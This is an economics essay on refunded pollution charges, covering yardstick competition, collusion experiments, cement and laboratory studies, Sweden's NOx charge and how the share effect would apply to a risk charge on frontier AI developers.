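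This version favors small firms. If A, B and C all had the same intensity, A would get back two-thirds of what it paid, while B and C would each get back a third more than they paid. It also subsidizes output less than the other full refunds, and with two firms it does not subsidize output at all. With four equal firms and a charge of 4, output would be 51.2, fairly close to the best level of 48, and welfare would be 1,147 out of a possible 1,152. That is unusually good for a scheme that returns all its revenue, but it depends on the numbers in the example.

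Basing the refund on the others' average can also make the incentive too strong. If firms choose their intensity before their output, a dirtier firm helps its rivals expand, as in the earlier two-stage game. With the demand curve of the worked example, two identical firms would abate until their marginal abatement cost was 1.5 times the charge, and four until it was 1.25 times. A regulator who wanted the four firms to stop at a marginal abatement cost of 4 would have to lower the charge to 3.2.

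### Yardstick competition and its weakness

Leaving a firm out of its own benchmark is a familiar idea in the regulation of monopolies. If a regulator lets a local water company charge whatever covers its costs, the company has little reason to reduce them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposes basing each company's price on the costs of identical companies elsewhere. A company that cuts its costs then keeps the saving, so each chooses the efficient amount of cost reduction. Shleifer compares the scheme to the way Medicare, the American health program for older people, pays hospitals according to a patient's diagnosis.

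Shleifer extends the method to companies that differ in ways the regulator can observe. A refund rule could make similar adjustments, for example by correcting the other firms' average for the fuel they burn. However, each adjustment would give firms something else to dispute.

Shleifer also acknowledged that "an important limitation of yardstick competition is its susceptibility to collusive manipulation". If all companies keep their costs high, they all get high prices. The equivalent in a refund pool is for all firms to keep their intensities high. Equal firms have zero net payments at any common intensity, so leaving each firm out of its own average does nothing to prevent collusion.

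It may even encourage them. Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, tested two price rules on pairs of students, who played the managers of local monopolies for 50 rounds. Each student chose a cost level and earned a benefit from letting costs rise. Under one rule, the highest price a student could charge was the other student's cost. Under the other, it was the average of both costs, much as an ordinary refund depends on an average that includes the firm itself. The pairs who faced the first rule should have done better if they acted separately:

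| | Price based on the other's cost | Price based on the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost predicted without collusion | 4 | 13.1 |
| Cost predicted with full collusion | 20 | 20 |
| Welfare predicted without collusion | 100% | 91% |
| Welfare observed | 76% | 88% |
| Pairs that colluded fully in over half the rounds | 56% | under 20% |

The theoretically better rule produced the worse outcome. Potters and colleagues had expected this because students who competed under that rule would each have earned only 144 per round, compared with 400 if they colluded. Under the average rule, competing students would have earned 353, so they had much less to gain from colluding. Potters and colleagues also suggest that collusive intentions were easier to recognize under the theoretically better rule, because a student who chose a high cost helped only the other player. Under the average rule, the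 same choice also raised the student's own price.

These results are a warning about refunds based on the other firms' intensity, but they may not fully apply to them. In the worked example with four firms, an agreement not to abate would be worth 28 to each firm under an ordinary refund and 49 under this rule. The one-time gain from cheating rises proportionally more, from 73 to 144. Cheating is therefore profitable at interest rates above about 34% under this rule, slightly lower than the 38% under an ordinary refund. On this measure, collusion is no easier under the new rule, though either agreement could hold at realistic interest rates.

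Theorists disagree about how serious the collusion problem is. Fujimoto (2012), in *Impossibility of collusion under N firm yardstick competition*, argues that the efficient outcome is not vulnerable to collusion among identical firms. But the students in the experiment were in identical positions and colluded, so relying on that result would be risky for a regulator when the same firms meet repeatedly.

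Adding a few firms may not help much either. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) studies prices based on a common average. In its theory, a larger number of equal firms can make collusion easier, while differences in firm size make it harder. A laboratory experiment suggests an even stronger effect of the number of firms. In the refund example, however, more firms make collusion harder. With ten equal firms instead of four, cheating becomes profitable at interest rates above about 16%, rather than 38%. That threshold would still be high enough to sustain an agreement if firms could observe one another's emissions every year.

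## Tests in simulated industries and laboratory markets

The theory assumes that firms know their costs and respond even to small incentives. Researchers have tested parts of it in two ways. Some fit a model to data from a real industry and then simulate a policy the industry has never faced. This gives an idea of how large the effects would be, but it can't test whether firms maximize profit, because the model assumes they do. Others pay people to run imaginary firms in a laboratory. The experimenter sets the costs and the demand, but the participants make their own decisions and may misread the rules or trade badly.

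### The American cement industry

Cement makers emit a lot of carbon dioxide, have few local rivals and often compete with imports, so both market power and leakage might justify subsidizing their output. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, simulate several ways of pricing the industry's emissions.

Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013) describe the cement industry in an earlier draft with the same title. Cement is heavy and cheap, and about three-quarters of American production travels less than 110 miles, so the country is divided into regional markets. Ships can carry cement cheaply, so coastal markets face competition from foreign plants, while inland markets are mostly sheltered from it. Imports grew from under 3% of the national market in 1980 to over 25% in 2006. Making a ton of cement costs about $40 and releases almost a ton of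 carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of $20 a ton would raise a plant's running costs by about half.

Fowlie and colleagues estimate their model from 25 years of data. In each period, firms decide whether to enter a regional market, leave it or change their capacity, taking into account what their rivals are likely to do. They then choose how much to produce within that capacity, as in Cournot competition. Once the model reproduces how firms behaved without a carbon price, the researchers add one and simulate how the industry adjusts over many years.

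They compare four policies. Under each of them, a plant needs a permit for every ton of carbon dioxide it emits:

| Policy | What cement makers receive | What importers pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auctioned permits | Nothing | Nothing |
| Permits based on past production | A fixed number of free permits | Nothing |
| Permits based on current output | Free permits for each ton of cement, at a preset rate | Nothing |
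| Auctioned permits with a border charge | Nothing | A charge on the average carbon content of imports |

In this model an auction has the same effect as a plain emission tax.

Fowlie and colleagues first set the carbon price equal to the harm from a ton of emissions. According to the Microeconomic Insights summary of the published study, *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, all four policies then lower welfare if the harm is less than $40 a ton. The auction does worst, with a loss of $18 billion at $30 a ton. A fixed number of free permits causes losses at any value below $60. The border charge and permits based on current output both raise welfare once the harm exceeds $40, and the border charge does better at high values because it prevents more leakage.

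The auction does badly because some firms shrink or close, which leaves the survivors with more market power. Imports that pollute just as much replace a substantial share of the lost production. A fixed number of free permits slows the closures but gives firms no reason to make more cement. Permits based on current output encourage production, so they reduce both problems.

A regulator could also keep the auction and aim for a lower carbon price. If each ton emitted does $45 of harm, the best price is only $5 in coastal markets and $15 inland. A border charge raises the best coastal price to $25, so competition from imports seems to account for about half of the original $40 gap between that price and the harm, and market power for most of the rest. Inland, where imports hardly matter, market power alone keeps the best price $30 below the harm.

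These results support Buchanan's objection to taxing emissions in full in concentrated industries. The economists Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied in 1984 that the gains from an emission tax would usually far exceed the losses from market power. In cement, that seems true only if carbon emissions do a lot of harm.

The losses depend heavily on closures and investment. In the 2013 draft, Fowlie and colleagues also ran a version in which firms could change output but not capacity. In that version, an auction at a carbon price of $21 caused a negligible loss, because production barely changed. When firms could also cut capacity or leave the industry, the loss exceeded $1 billion. A model with a fixed set of plants may therefore understate the value of subsidizing output, at least in an industry where plants are expensive and imports can replace their output.

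At a given carbon price, though, permits based on output cut emissions less than an auction does. This makes them look better in the first comparison, because when the assumed harm from emissions is low, the policy that cuts emissions least also does the least economic damage. Fowlie and colleagues therefore compare the cost of achieving the same domestic cut. The auction is still the least efficient policy. Once they allow for leakage, even the first cuts under an auction cost close to $40 a ton on average. The border charge is the cheapest way to cut emissions, because it also reduces emissions abroad.

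The model probably overstates the cost of carbon pricing. It leaves out switching to cleaner fuels and capturing carbon, because the historical data contain no examples of either, so simulated emissions closely follow production. It also leaves out the benefit of reducing soot and other local pollution from cement kilns when production falls. Because firms in the model can do so little to become cleaner, the study is much more informative about whether to subsidize output than about whether firms would still abate under a refund.

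In the cement model, the government sets the number of permits per ton of cement in advance, so the subsidy works like a fixed rebate. The permit price comes from a national market that covers many industries, and the model assumes that cement makers cannot affect it. A firm that lowers its emissions therefore keeps the whole saving, so the model does not test the share effect.

If the government instead refunded a carbon charge within the cement industry, the share of the charge each company faced would depend on how large a pool the refunds were shared across. The largest company owned 15.9% of national capacity for clinker, which is ground to make cement. If it had the same share of a national refund pool, it would face about 84% of the charge. In a separate pool for a region with four equal producers, each would face 75%.

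### A performance standard in the laboratory

Buckley, Mestelman and Muller (2005), in *Baseline-and-Credit Emission Permit Trading*, tested the output subsidy in six sessions, each with eight students at McMaster University in Canada. In three sessions, students received a fixed number of free permits, and in the other three they faced a tradable performance standard. After a training period, each student ran a firm for ten paid rounds. Students earned about $39 on average, including a flat fee for the training.

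There were four types of firm, with two students for each. The cleaner firms had higher costs, and Buckley and colleagues chose the numbers so that a unit of output cost society the same whoever made it:

| Type | Emissions per unit | Production cost | Harm from emissions | Total cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| B | 4 | 96 | 64 | 160 |
| C | 6 | 64 | 96 | 160 |
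| D | 8 | 32 | 128 | 160 |

The students could not change their emission intensity, but after each round they could add or remove one unit of capacity. A computer simulated the buyers, whose demand was *P* = 320 − 5*Q*. At the best outcome, the price is 160, output is 32 and emissions are 160.

Under the cap, the students shared 160 permits per round. The theory predicts a permit price of 16, equal to the harm from a unit of emissions, which leads to the best outcome. Under the performance standard, a firm could emit 5 per unit of output for free. A type A firm therefore earned 3 credits on each unit it made, while a type D firm had to buy 3. At a credit price of 16, these trades would bring both firms' costs to 80:

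- **Type A:** 128 − 3 × 16 = 80
- **Type D:** 32 + 3 × 16 = 80

The same is true of types B and C. Competition should then push the price down to 80, which raises output to 48 and emissions to 240. This price leaves out the implicit subsidy of 80, which is 5 free units of emissions worth 16 each. Welfare would be 25% lower than under the cap.

The results were close to these predictions. The table gives averages for rounds 6 to 9, which leave out the students' early mistakes and any odd behavior in the last round:

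| | Cap, predicted | Cap, observed | Standard, predicted | Standard, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 32 | 32.6 | 48 | 47.3 |
| Emissions | 160 | 160.0 | 240 | 215.8 |
| Capacity | 32 | 36.6 | 48 | 48.2 |
| Price of a permit or credit | 16 | 15.0 | 16 | 9.6 |
| Permits or credits in storage | 0 | 32.5 | 0 | 122.6 |
| Welfare, as a share of the best possible | 100% | 88% | 75% | 75% |

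Output was 45% higher under the standard than under the cap, and emissions were 35% higher. Three sessions per rule is a small sample, but the lowest session output under the standard was 45, and the highest under the cap was 34. If the rule made no difference, the three sessions under the standard would have the three highest outputs only one time in 20.

Emissions under the standard fell short of the prediction mainly because the students hoarded credits. At an output of 47.3, the standard allowed emissions of about 237, so around 21 credits per round went unused. Credits were worthless when the experiment ended, so saving so many was a mistake. With more rounds, the students might have used them, bringing emissions closer to 240.

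The evidence on welfare is weaker. The gap was 13 percentage points instead of the predicted 25, and was not statistically significant. Two of the sessions under the cap reached 95% and 99% of the best possible welfare, but the third reached only 70%. In that session, the students built almost nine units of capacity that they could not use because they lacked permits. At an average cost of 80 per unit, this idle capacity accounts for most of the loss, which suggests that poor planning can waste some of the advantage a cap may have in theory.

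The experiment also provides little evidence about industries with few firms. The software automatically sold everything a student could produce, so students could restrict output only by building less capacity. Eight Cournot firms with these costs would have stopped at a total output of about 43 under the standard. The students started at 32 and kept expanding until they reached 48, as a large number of small competitors would.

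### Changing intensity as well as output

The performance standard differed from the cap in more than the subsidy. Its rules were harder to understand, and students could sell credits only in the round after they had earned them. To check whether such details mattered, Buckley (2004), in *Implications of Alternative Emission Trading Plans*, ran six sessions in which each firm had a fixed capacity of 4 units but could choose its emission intensity. Since a subsidy cannot raise output when capacity is fixed, the two rules should lead to the same result. Buckley, Mestelman and Muller (2006) later published these sessions as a journal article. The averages for rounds 6 to 9 were:

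| | Predicted for both rules | Cap, observed | Standard, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 32 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Emissions | 160 | 171.0 | 171.6 |
| Price of a permit or credit | 16 | 8.4 | 18.9 |

Emissions were almost identical. Together with the 35% difference when capacity could change, this is good evidence that the subsidy, rather than the unfamiliar rules, caused the extra emissions.

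The prices differed more than the theory predicts. In the first nine rounds, credits under the standard sold for an average of almost 32, twice the predicted price. Output was slightly lower under the cap, probably because a student who mistakenly sold too many permits could not make up for it. Under the standard, a student without credits could still produce by choosing an intensity of 5. A refunded charge might work more smoothly than either market, because the regulator sets the price and firms have no permits to run out of.

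In *Production Capacity and Abatement Technology Strategies in Emissions Trading Markets*, Buckley, Mestelman and Muller (2014) report a later experiment in which participants chose both intensity and capacity. Output and emissions were again too high under the standard. To the researchers' surprise, the clean firms led the expansion. This fits the 2005 sessions, where average intensity under the standard was about 4.6 instead of 5, so the cleaner firms must have made more than their predicted share of output.

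Friesen, MacKenzie and Shen, an independent team, ran the most recent comparison, *An Experimental Comparison of Cap- and Intensity-based Pollution Markets* (2026). They also let participants choose their output and trade permits. Their registered plan, *An Experimental Analysis of Intensity-Based Emissions Trading Schemes* (2025), was for 12 groups of 12 people, with six groups under each rule. This is a stronger test than the McMaster sessions because it has more groups and each group is larger.

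Output was significantly higher when the rule limited average emissions per unit of output than when it capped total emissions. Permit prices and total abatement were also higher, which makes sense because more output creates more pollution to remove. Under both rules, firms divided abatement among themselves at close to the lowest possible cost. But high-cost firms produced much more than predicted, which reduced total profits. An output subsidy may therefore do more harm than theory suggests when firms' production costs differ, if inefficient firms are slow to cut back.

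In August 2025, Friesen and colleagues registered a second experiment, *The independence of initial allocation in pollution markets*. It compares five ways of dividing a fixed number of permits among firms, so it does not test a subsidy to output.

In Friesen and colleagues' experiment, industry profits were lower under the intensity rule than under the cap. The difference was large in Buckley and colleagues' 2005 sessions, where firms' profits came to 83% of the best possible welfare under the cap, but firms lost a little money under the standard. Firms did better under the cap because it gave them free permits worth 2,560 per round at the predicted price, while under the standard, competition passed the value of the free emissions on to buyers. Firms that prefer a refund to a plain tax may therefore like a fixed number of free permits even better, so the refund's political advantage depends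 on which alternatives are available.

### The share effect remains untested

None of these experiments tests the share effect, because under a performance standard no student can change the number of free emissions per unit of output.

Even if Buckley had replaced the standard with a refunded charge, the share effect might have been too small to notice. With eight equal firms and a charge of 16, the effective charge would be 14. At the abatement costs in the fixed-capacity sessions, the last step down in intensity would cost type A firms 14.6 and type B firms 15.5, more than the effective charge, so they would choose intensities of 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4. Total emissions would be 176 instead of 160. But emissions differed by as much as 24 between sessions under the same rule, so three sessions per rule could easily have failed to reveal a difference of 16.

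The closest laboratory evidence comes from Potters and colleagues' experiment on yardstick competition. When prices depended on the average of both students' costs, welfare was 88% of the maximum, close to the level predicted for students who allow for their own influence on the average. If students had ignored that influence, welfare should have reached 100%. This suggests that people notice such an incentive, but some pairs colluded, which also lowers welfare.

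A direct test would need smaller groups. An experimenter could compare emission intensity under a refund and a fixed rebate in groups of different sizes, and see whether the gap grows as the groups shrink. Small groups may also collude, so high emissions could reflect an unspoken agreement not to abate instead of each participant's own response to the refund. Giving participants new partners in every round would help prevent this.

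## Evidence from charges and rebates in use

Sweden has refunded a charge on nitrogen oxides for more than thirty years, long enough to show whether firms cut their emission intensity and keep producing, as the theory predicts. But so many firms share the refund that the scheme can show little about the share effect. Some industries that are more concentrated also receive support linked to output, but the regulator usually sets the rates in advance, so these cases do not test the share effect either.

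### Sweden's charge

Nitrogen oxides, which form when fuel burns, acidify lakes and harm people's lungs. The Swedish parliament decided in 1990 to charge large boilers and similar plants 40 kronor per kilogram emitted from January 1992. According to *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010), the government wanted emissions measured continuously because they depend on how a plant runs and not just on its fuel. The measuring equipment was too expensive for small plants, so only large plants were charged, and the refund kept them from losing business to small ones.

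At first the charge covered plants that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of useful energy a year. Parliament lowered the threshold to 40 GWh in 1996 and 25 GWh in 1997. The rate rose to 50 kronor in 2008. The pool includes power and heating plants, waste incinerators, and boilers in the paper, wood, chemical, food and metal industries.

Operators report their emissions and energy after the end of each year. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency adds up the charges, subtracts its costs and a reserve, and divides the rest by the energy produced to get the refund per megawatt-hour (MWh). The agency's annual results, *Kväveoxidavgiften* (Naturvårdsverket, 2025), show that 288 facilities owed 573 million kronor for 2024 and received 8.61 kronor per MWh. A plant with average emissions per MWh owed about 8.80 kronor per MWh, so it got back nearly all of its payment. Nobody knows the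 refund per MWh until the year is over, so this is a refunded charge rather than a fixed rebate.

The scheme was still running in 2026. In March, Sweden notified the European Commission of the Swedish EPA's *Regulations amending the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency Regulations on measuring equipment* (2026), which update the technical requirements for measuring the emissions.

### Intensity fell and output rose

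The broad pattern is what the many-firm theory predicts:

| Year | Production units | Useful energy (GWh) | Emission intensity (kg per GWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 182 | about 37,500 | 407 | about 15,300 |
| 2000 | 363 | 51,399 | 248 | 12,765 |
| 2007 | 415 | 66,439 | 205 | 13,590 |
| 2015 | 401 | 66,562 | 171 | 11,391 |
| 2024 | 415 | 65,217 | 176 | 11,453 |

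Between 1992 and 2024, intensity fell by 57% and output rose by 74%, so total emissions fell by only about a quarter. Most of the improvement came early, and intensity has barely changed since the mid-2010s. Naturvårdsverket says the reductions have stagnated.

The growth in output is weak evidence that the refund works as a subsidy. Part of the growth came from lower thresholds, which brought in more plants. From 1992 to 1995, before the threshold changed, output from plants above 50 GWh, excluding those that run only at peak times, rose by about 24%. But the number of these plants also grew from 180 to 208, and output per plant rose by only 8%. Demand for heat and power also changes for many reasons other than the refund. Output in the pool fell from 85,476 GWh in 2010 to 73,225 GWh in 2011, while the refund per MWh changed by less than one krona.

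The subsidy was also too small to explain much of the growth. Fischer puts it at about 10 kronor per MWh, when the variable cost of generating electricity in combined heat and power plants was about 100 to 200 kronor. Even if a 10% lower cost cut prices by 10% and buyers bought 5% more, that would account for little of the 74% rise.

Höglund-Isaksson's estimate from a survey of 114 plants supports the same conclusion. In the first five years, the charge cost society 25 to 40 kronor for each kilogram of emissions it prevented. Only about 3% of that cost came from the excess output the refund encouraged. Abatement accounted for about half, measurement for a fifth, and increases in other pollutants for nearly a quarter. The 3% was calculated from theory rather than from an observed change in output, but it suggests that the output subsidy did little harm in this case.

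The clearest sign that firms adjusted their output comes from the scheme's threshold. When it dropped in 1996, 16 plants that had never been in the scheme appeared in the data, producing between 50 and 70 GWh each and with no equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suspect that several of them had been holding production just below 50 GWh to stay out. Together they made 1.7% of the large plants' output, so the loss was modest. Their owners apparently saw the scheme as a cost despite the refund, probably because they would have had to pay for measuring equipment and their plants would have been dirtier than average.

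### Separating the charge from other causes

A good test would compare similar plants with and without the charge, but all the large plants in the covered industries became subject to it on the same day. Swedish authorities had also begun to set emission limits for individual plants in 1988. Researchers have therefore had to look for less direct evidence of the charge's effect.

The timing of abatement is one sign that the charge had an effect. The share of plants that reported having some form of abatement in place rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% in 1993 and 72% by 1995. It dropped to 60% when the smaller plants joined in 1997 and was back to almost 70% by 2000. Late reporting may account for part of the first jump, since the agency began collecting this information only in 1992. The recovery after 1997 is harder to explain that way.

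Plant managers gave a more mixed account in the survey of 114 plants, which covered 162 measures that had reduced emissions. They said they would not have taken 47% of these measures without the charge. They took another 22% mainly to meet the emission limits and 31% for other reasons, such as saving money or reducing sulfur emissions. These percentages are rough because managers had to judge in retrospect what they would have done without the charge, but the answers still suggest that the charge did not cause the whole decline.

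Comparing emissions with the permit limits provides better evidence. In a sample of 73 plants that were in the scheme in both 1997 and 2001, emissions were on average 40% below what each plant's permit allowed. Plants with generous limits were about as clean as plants with strict ones. If the limits had been driving abatement, plants would have had no reason to cut emissions so far below them.

Continuous measurement probably helped reduce emissions independently of the charge. About a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing, because engineers could adjust air supply and temperature once they saw how emissions responded. The emission intensity that energy plants could achieve at no extra cost fell from 557 kg per GWh in 1991 to about 300 in 1996. Requiring the same instruments without a charge might have achieved some of this, but managers would have had less reason to act on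 the readings.

Plants that never reported any abatement equipment also became cleaner. Among large plants without such equipment, average emission intensity fell from 402 kg per GWh in 1992 to 234 in 2007. Some of this fall came from better operation, and some came from changes in which plants were in the group. The 63 plants that installed equipment in 1993 had been 20% dirtier than those that waited, so the group's average fell when they left.

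Two comparisons with emissions outside the Swedish scheme suggest that the charge reduced emissions, although neither is a close comparison. France introduced a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1990 at about 1% of the Swedish rate, and researchers found no measurable effect. But France also did not require continuous measurement and spent the revenue on subsidies for equipment and research, so the rate was not the only difference. Within Sweden, industry's combustion emissions have halved since 1990, while emissions from industrial processes, which the charge does not cover, have fallen by only about 18%. However, process emissions may be harder to reduce.

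In 2008 the charge rose from 40 to 50 kronor in a single step. Intensity fell by 11% over the next four years, compared with 14% over the previous four, so the increase did not visibly speed up abatement. Plants had perhaps used up their cheap options by then, and inflation had eroded the old rate. In a 2009 draft of their paper, Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner calculate that the charge had lost 28% of its real value by 2007. The increase restored it only to about 90% of the 1992 level, and the rate has not changed since.

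These findings are good evidence that a high refunded charge, combined with strict measurement, led to a lot of abatement, especially in the early years, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the response. In 1996, energy plants had an average emission intensity of 289 kg per GWh, close to the 300 predicted from estimates of their abatement costs. Paper mills averaged 336 against a predicted 250, and chemical and food plants averaged 235 against a predicted 100. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that energy was a side issue for managers in these industries, while many energy plants were publicly owned and had environmental as well as financial goals.

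### Keeping good ideas private

A refund may also make firms less willing to share what they learn, even in a large pool. Suppose a plant with 1% of the pool's output discovers a better way to run a boiler, and sharing it would cut the other plants' emissions by 10%. Sharing the method would cost the plant nothing under a plain tax, but under the refund it would shrink the pool's revenue, and therefore the plant's own refund, by almost 10%. At the 2024 rates, the plant would lose about 560,000 kronor a year.

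Unlike the share effect, this loss does not shrink in a large pool, because the emissions of all the other plants fall at once. A plant with a patent could make up for the loss by charging others to use its method. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner think the problem may have mattered in Sweden, where many improvements were small adjustments that nobody could patent, but they do not show that any plant withheld information.

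### How large were the largest pool shares?

Fischer reported in 2003 that no producer had more than about 2% of the pool. If so, even the largest faced an effective charge of 39.20 kronor, close to the full 40. The Swedish case therefore supports the theory for many firms but offers little evidence about a pool of three or four companies.

Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner give a much higher figure: the largest share of output any single owner had produced in one year was 12%. The two numbers may refer to different years, or Fischer's may refer to plants rather than companies. The company's share matters here because, under the Swedish Code of Statutes' *Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides from Energy Production Act* (1990), the charge is calculated for each production unit, but the refund goes to the operator.

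An owner with a 12% share would have faced an effective charge of 35.20 kronor, a noticeable reduction for that company. The Swedish EPA's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13 on measuring equipment* (2025) counts 205 operators in 2023. If one of them held 12% and the others shared the rest equally, the average effective charge would still be about 98% of the nominal one. The share effect therefore matters little for the Swedish pool, even if the 2% figure is too low.

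The Swedish data show how one company's bill affects everyone's refund. In 2018 the agency rejected several companies' measurements. When that happens, the law sets emissions by formula, generally at a level equal to 0.9 kg per MWh of fuel, about five times what the average plant emits per MWh of useful energy. The pool's recorded emissions rose by 7% while its output hardly changed, and the refund rose from 8.41 to 8.86 kronor per MWh. A year later it was back at 8.41. The companies whose measurements were rejected paid more, and each got a small part of its extra payment back through the higher refund. The episode cannot show whether any company takes this effect on the refund into account when it decides how much to abate.

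### Proposals that would change the pool

The pool may soon grow. In autumn 2024 the Swedish government announced it would extend the charge to recovery boilers, which burn a residue from making pulp and account for most of industry's process emissions of nitrogen oxides. In May 2025 the forest industry's association still described the change as a possibility (Skogsindustrierna, 2025). An earlier proposal from the agency Naturvårdsverket, *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, ranked covering more sources as the first priority and refunding less of the money as the second.

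Some in the forest industry would prefer a separate pool for each industry. It is easy to see why. In 2024 paper and pulp mills paid a net 42.6 million kronor into the scheme and wood companies paid 22.7 million, while power and heating plants received 34.7 million. Separate pools would end these transfers, but they would also bring the share effect into a scheme that has largely avoided it:

| Industry | Production units, 2024 | Effective charge if each unit had a different owner and equal output |
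| --- | --- | --- |
| Metals | 4 | 37.50 kronor |
| Food | 11 | 45.50 kronor |
| Chemicals | 23 | 47.80 kronor |
| Paper and pulp | 48 | 49.00 kronor |
| Whole pool | 415 | 49.90 kronor |

These are upper limits, because a company with several units or one unusually large unit would have a larger share. The industries with the fewest plants would have the least reason to abate, although all would face the same nominal charge of 50 kronor.

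### Preset rates in concentrated industries

European cement makers have few local competitors, and the European Union has long given them free carbon permits. Between 2013 and 2020, a plant's allocation depended mainly on its past production and an industry-wide benchmark. To avoid rewarding plants that had almost stopped producing, the EU halved the allocation if output fell below 50% of its historical level, and cut it further at 25% and 10%.

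The allocation did not shrink if a plant became cleaner, so there was no share effect within the period. But plants could gain by raising output enough to reach a threshold. Suppose a plant used to make a million tonnes a year and received 750,000 permits. If demand dropped to 450,000 tonnes, it would get only 375,000 permits. By making another 50,000 tonnes, it could get the other 375,000 back, or 7.5 permits for each extra tonne. At a permit price of 10 euros, that is worth 75 euros a tonne, which could make it profitable to produce cement for which there was little demand.

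Branger and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations, and Activity Level Thresholds*, found that cement makers did respond in this way, raising output at some plants to reach a threshold. Operators of Swedish boilers below 50 GWh did the reverse, holding output down to avoid a cost. In both cases, firms responded to a threshold at which a small change in output made a large difference to what they paid or received. A refund would not create such a threshold once a firm is in the pool, because it rises smoothly with output. The cement case therefore shows a problem with thresholds more than with output subsidies in general.

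Canada's output-based pricing, a tradable performance standard, comes closer to a smooth payment. Because the regulator sets the standard in advance, even the only producer in an industry keeps the full saving from becoming cleaner, as long as it cannot affect the price of credits. Strong abatement by a large Canadian firm would therefore show that a price on emissions can work alongside support for output, but not that the firm would abate as much under a refunded charge.

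Firms' behavior can still affect a preset rate over time. If a regulator bases the next standard on an industry's recent average, part of the share effect returns with a delay, as it does when a rebate pays out the previous year's revenue. Firms can also claim that their product needs its own standard, or report output in whatever unit earns the most credits. An evaluation would need to cover how the regulator revises its standards as well as the rule for a single year.

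### What data would reveal the share effect

The most direct evidence would come from comparing abatement by firms with different shares of the pool. Sweden publishes much of the data needed. For example, Naturvårdsverket's results for 2016 list energy, emissions and net payments for each facility, sorted by company name. A researcher could add up the figures for each company's facilities and check whether larger owners run dirtier plants.

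Simply comparing the emission rates of large and small owners would probably be misleading. In 2007, plants above 50 GWh emitted 194 kg per GWh, while those between 25 and 50 GWh emitted 330. Large boilers are cheaper to clean per unit of output, and some of the best equipment is not sold for small ones. If large owners also have large boilers, they will look cleaner whether or not the share effect weakens their incentive to cut emissions. The comparison would have to match boilers of similar size, age and fuel.

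The effect would also be small in Sweden. Suppose the charge caused the whole fall in intensity from 407 to 176 kg per GWh, and each krona contributed equally. An owner with 2% of the pool would then emit about 5 kg per GWh more than a very small owner with identical boilers. An owner with 12% would emit about 28 kg more, and one with 25% about 58 kg more. Since other causes explain part of the fall, the true differences would be smaller. Paper mills' intensities in 1996 differed from their predicted values by an average of 86 kg per GWh, so an effect of 5 kg would be almost impossible to detect.

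Sales of plants might provide a clearer test. If a small town sells its heating plant to a company with 12% of the pool, the boiler stays the same but its effective charge drops by almost 12%. The plant should then become slightly dirtier, or improve more slowly than it would have. New owners change other things too, so a researcher would want to compare these sales with sales to small companies.

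Changes in the rules could also help. Adding the smaller plants in 1997 barely changed existing shares, because the plants above 50 GWh still made over 90% of the output. A lower refund would be more useful because it would raise the effective charge more for large owners. If Sweden refunded only half of the revenue, the effective charge would rise from 44 to 47 kronor for an owner with 12% of output, but only from 49.50 to 49.75 for an owner with 1%. Large owners should then abate more relative to small ones.

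The best data would come from a pool with only a few members, ideally one where the regulator switched from a refund to a fixed rebate of the same size. If the firms were acting separately under the refund, the largest should have been furthest from its efficient level of abatement and should move most toward it after the switch. If they had quietly agreed not to abate, firms of every size should have been abating very little, and all of them should abate more after the switch. Researchers could not tell these two cases apart from total emissions alone, so the regulator would need to publish each firm's output, emissions and abatement costs.

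## Frontier AI developers as a refund pool

A few companies build the most capable AI models, so a risk charge refunded to them would be subject to the share effect. The size of the effect would depend on which companies belong to the pool and how the regulator measures their output.

Recent proposals would tax AI companies for the harm they cause, reward them for safety work or refund what they pay, but none of those below refunds a charge on risk in proportion to output. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) comes closest. It proposes a tax credit for safety research and would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety programs. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel also supports corrective taxes on unsafe AI. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a credit for security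 research without any charge. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) combines a tax with a rebate to the firms that pay it, but the tax is on automation and the rebate is a lump sum. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) aims to make AI more efficient, and *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) mainly addresses lost tax revenue and falling living standards.

This section applies an economic theory of pollution to AI. Emissions correspond to expected harm to others, emission intensity to expected harm per unit of output, and abatement to safety work such as testing and monitoring.

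A refund rule also makes the strong assumption that a regulator can measure expected harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that a corrective tax falls short of the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. They propose that the regulator decide whether a model needs a trial in a restricted setting before public release. If they are right, a refund rule solves only the smaller part of the problem.

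### An invented pool of four developers

Suppose four developers have pool shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, like the unequal firms in the earlier example. They face effective charges of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the nominal rate, or 70% on average when weighted by pool share.

Suppose the charge is $1 for each $1 of expected harm, and a new $65 million monitoring system would prevent $100 million of expected harm at any developer that buys it. The largest developer would save $100 million in charges but lose $40 million of its refund. That $60 million gain is less than the system's cost, so it wouldn't buy the system. The other three would buy it because they would lose less of their refunds.

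### Shares by revenue

Real pool shares are harder to determine. The best revenue figures are for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both figures are run rates, which project recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which takes the figure from a securities filing. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

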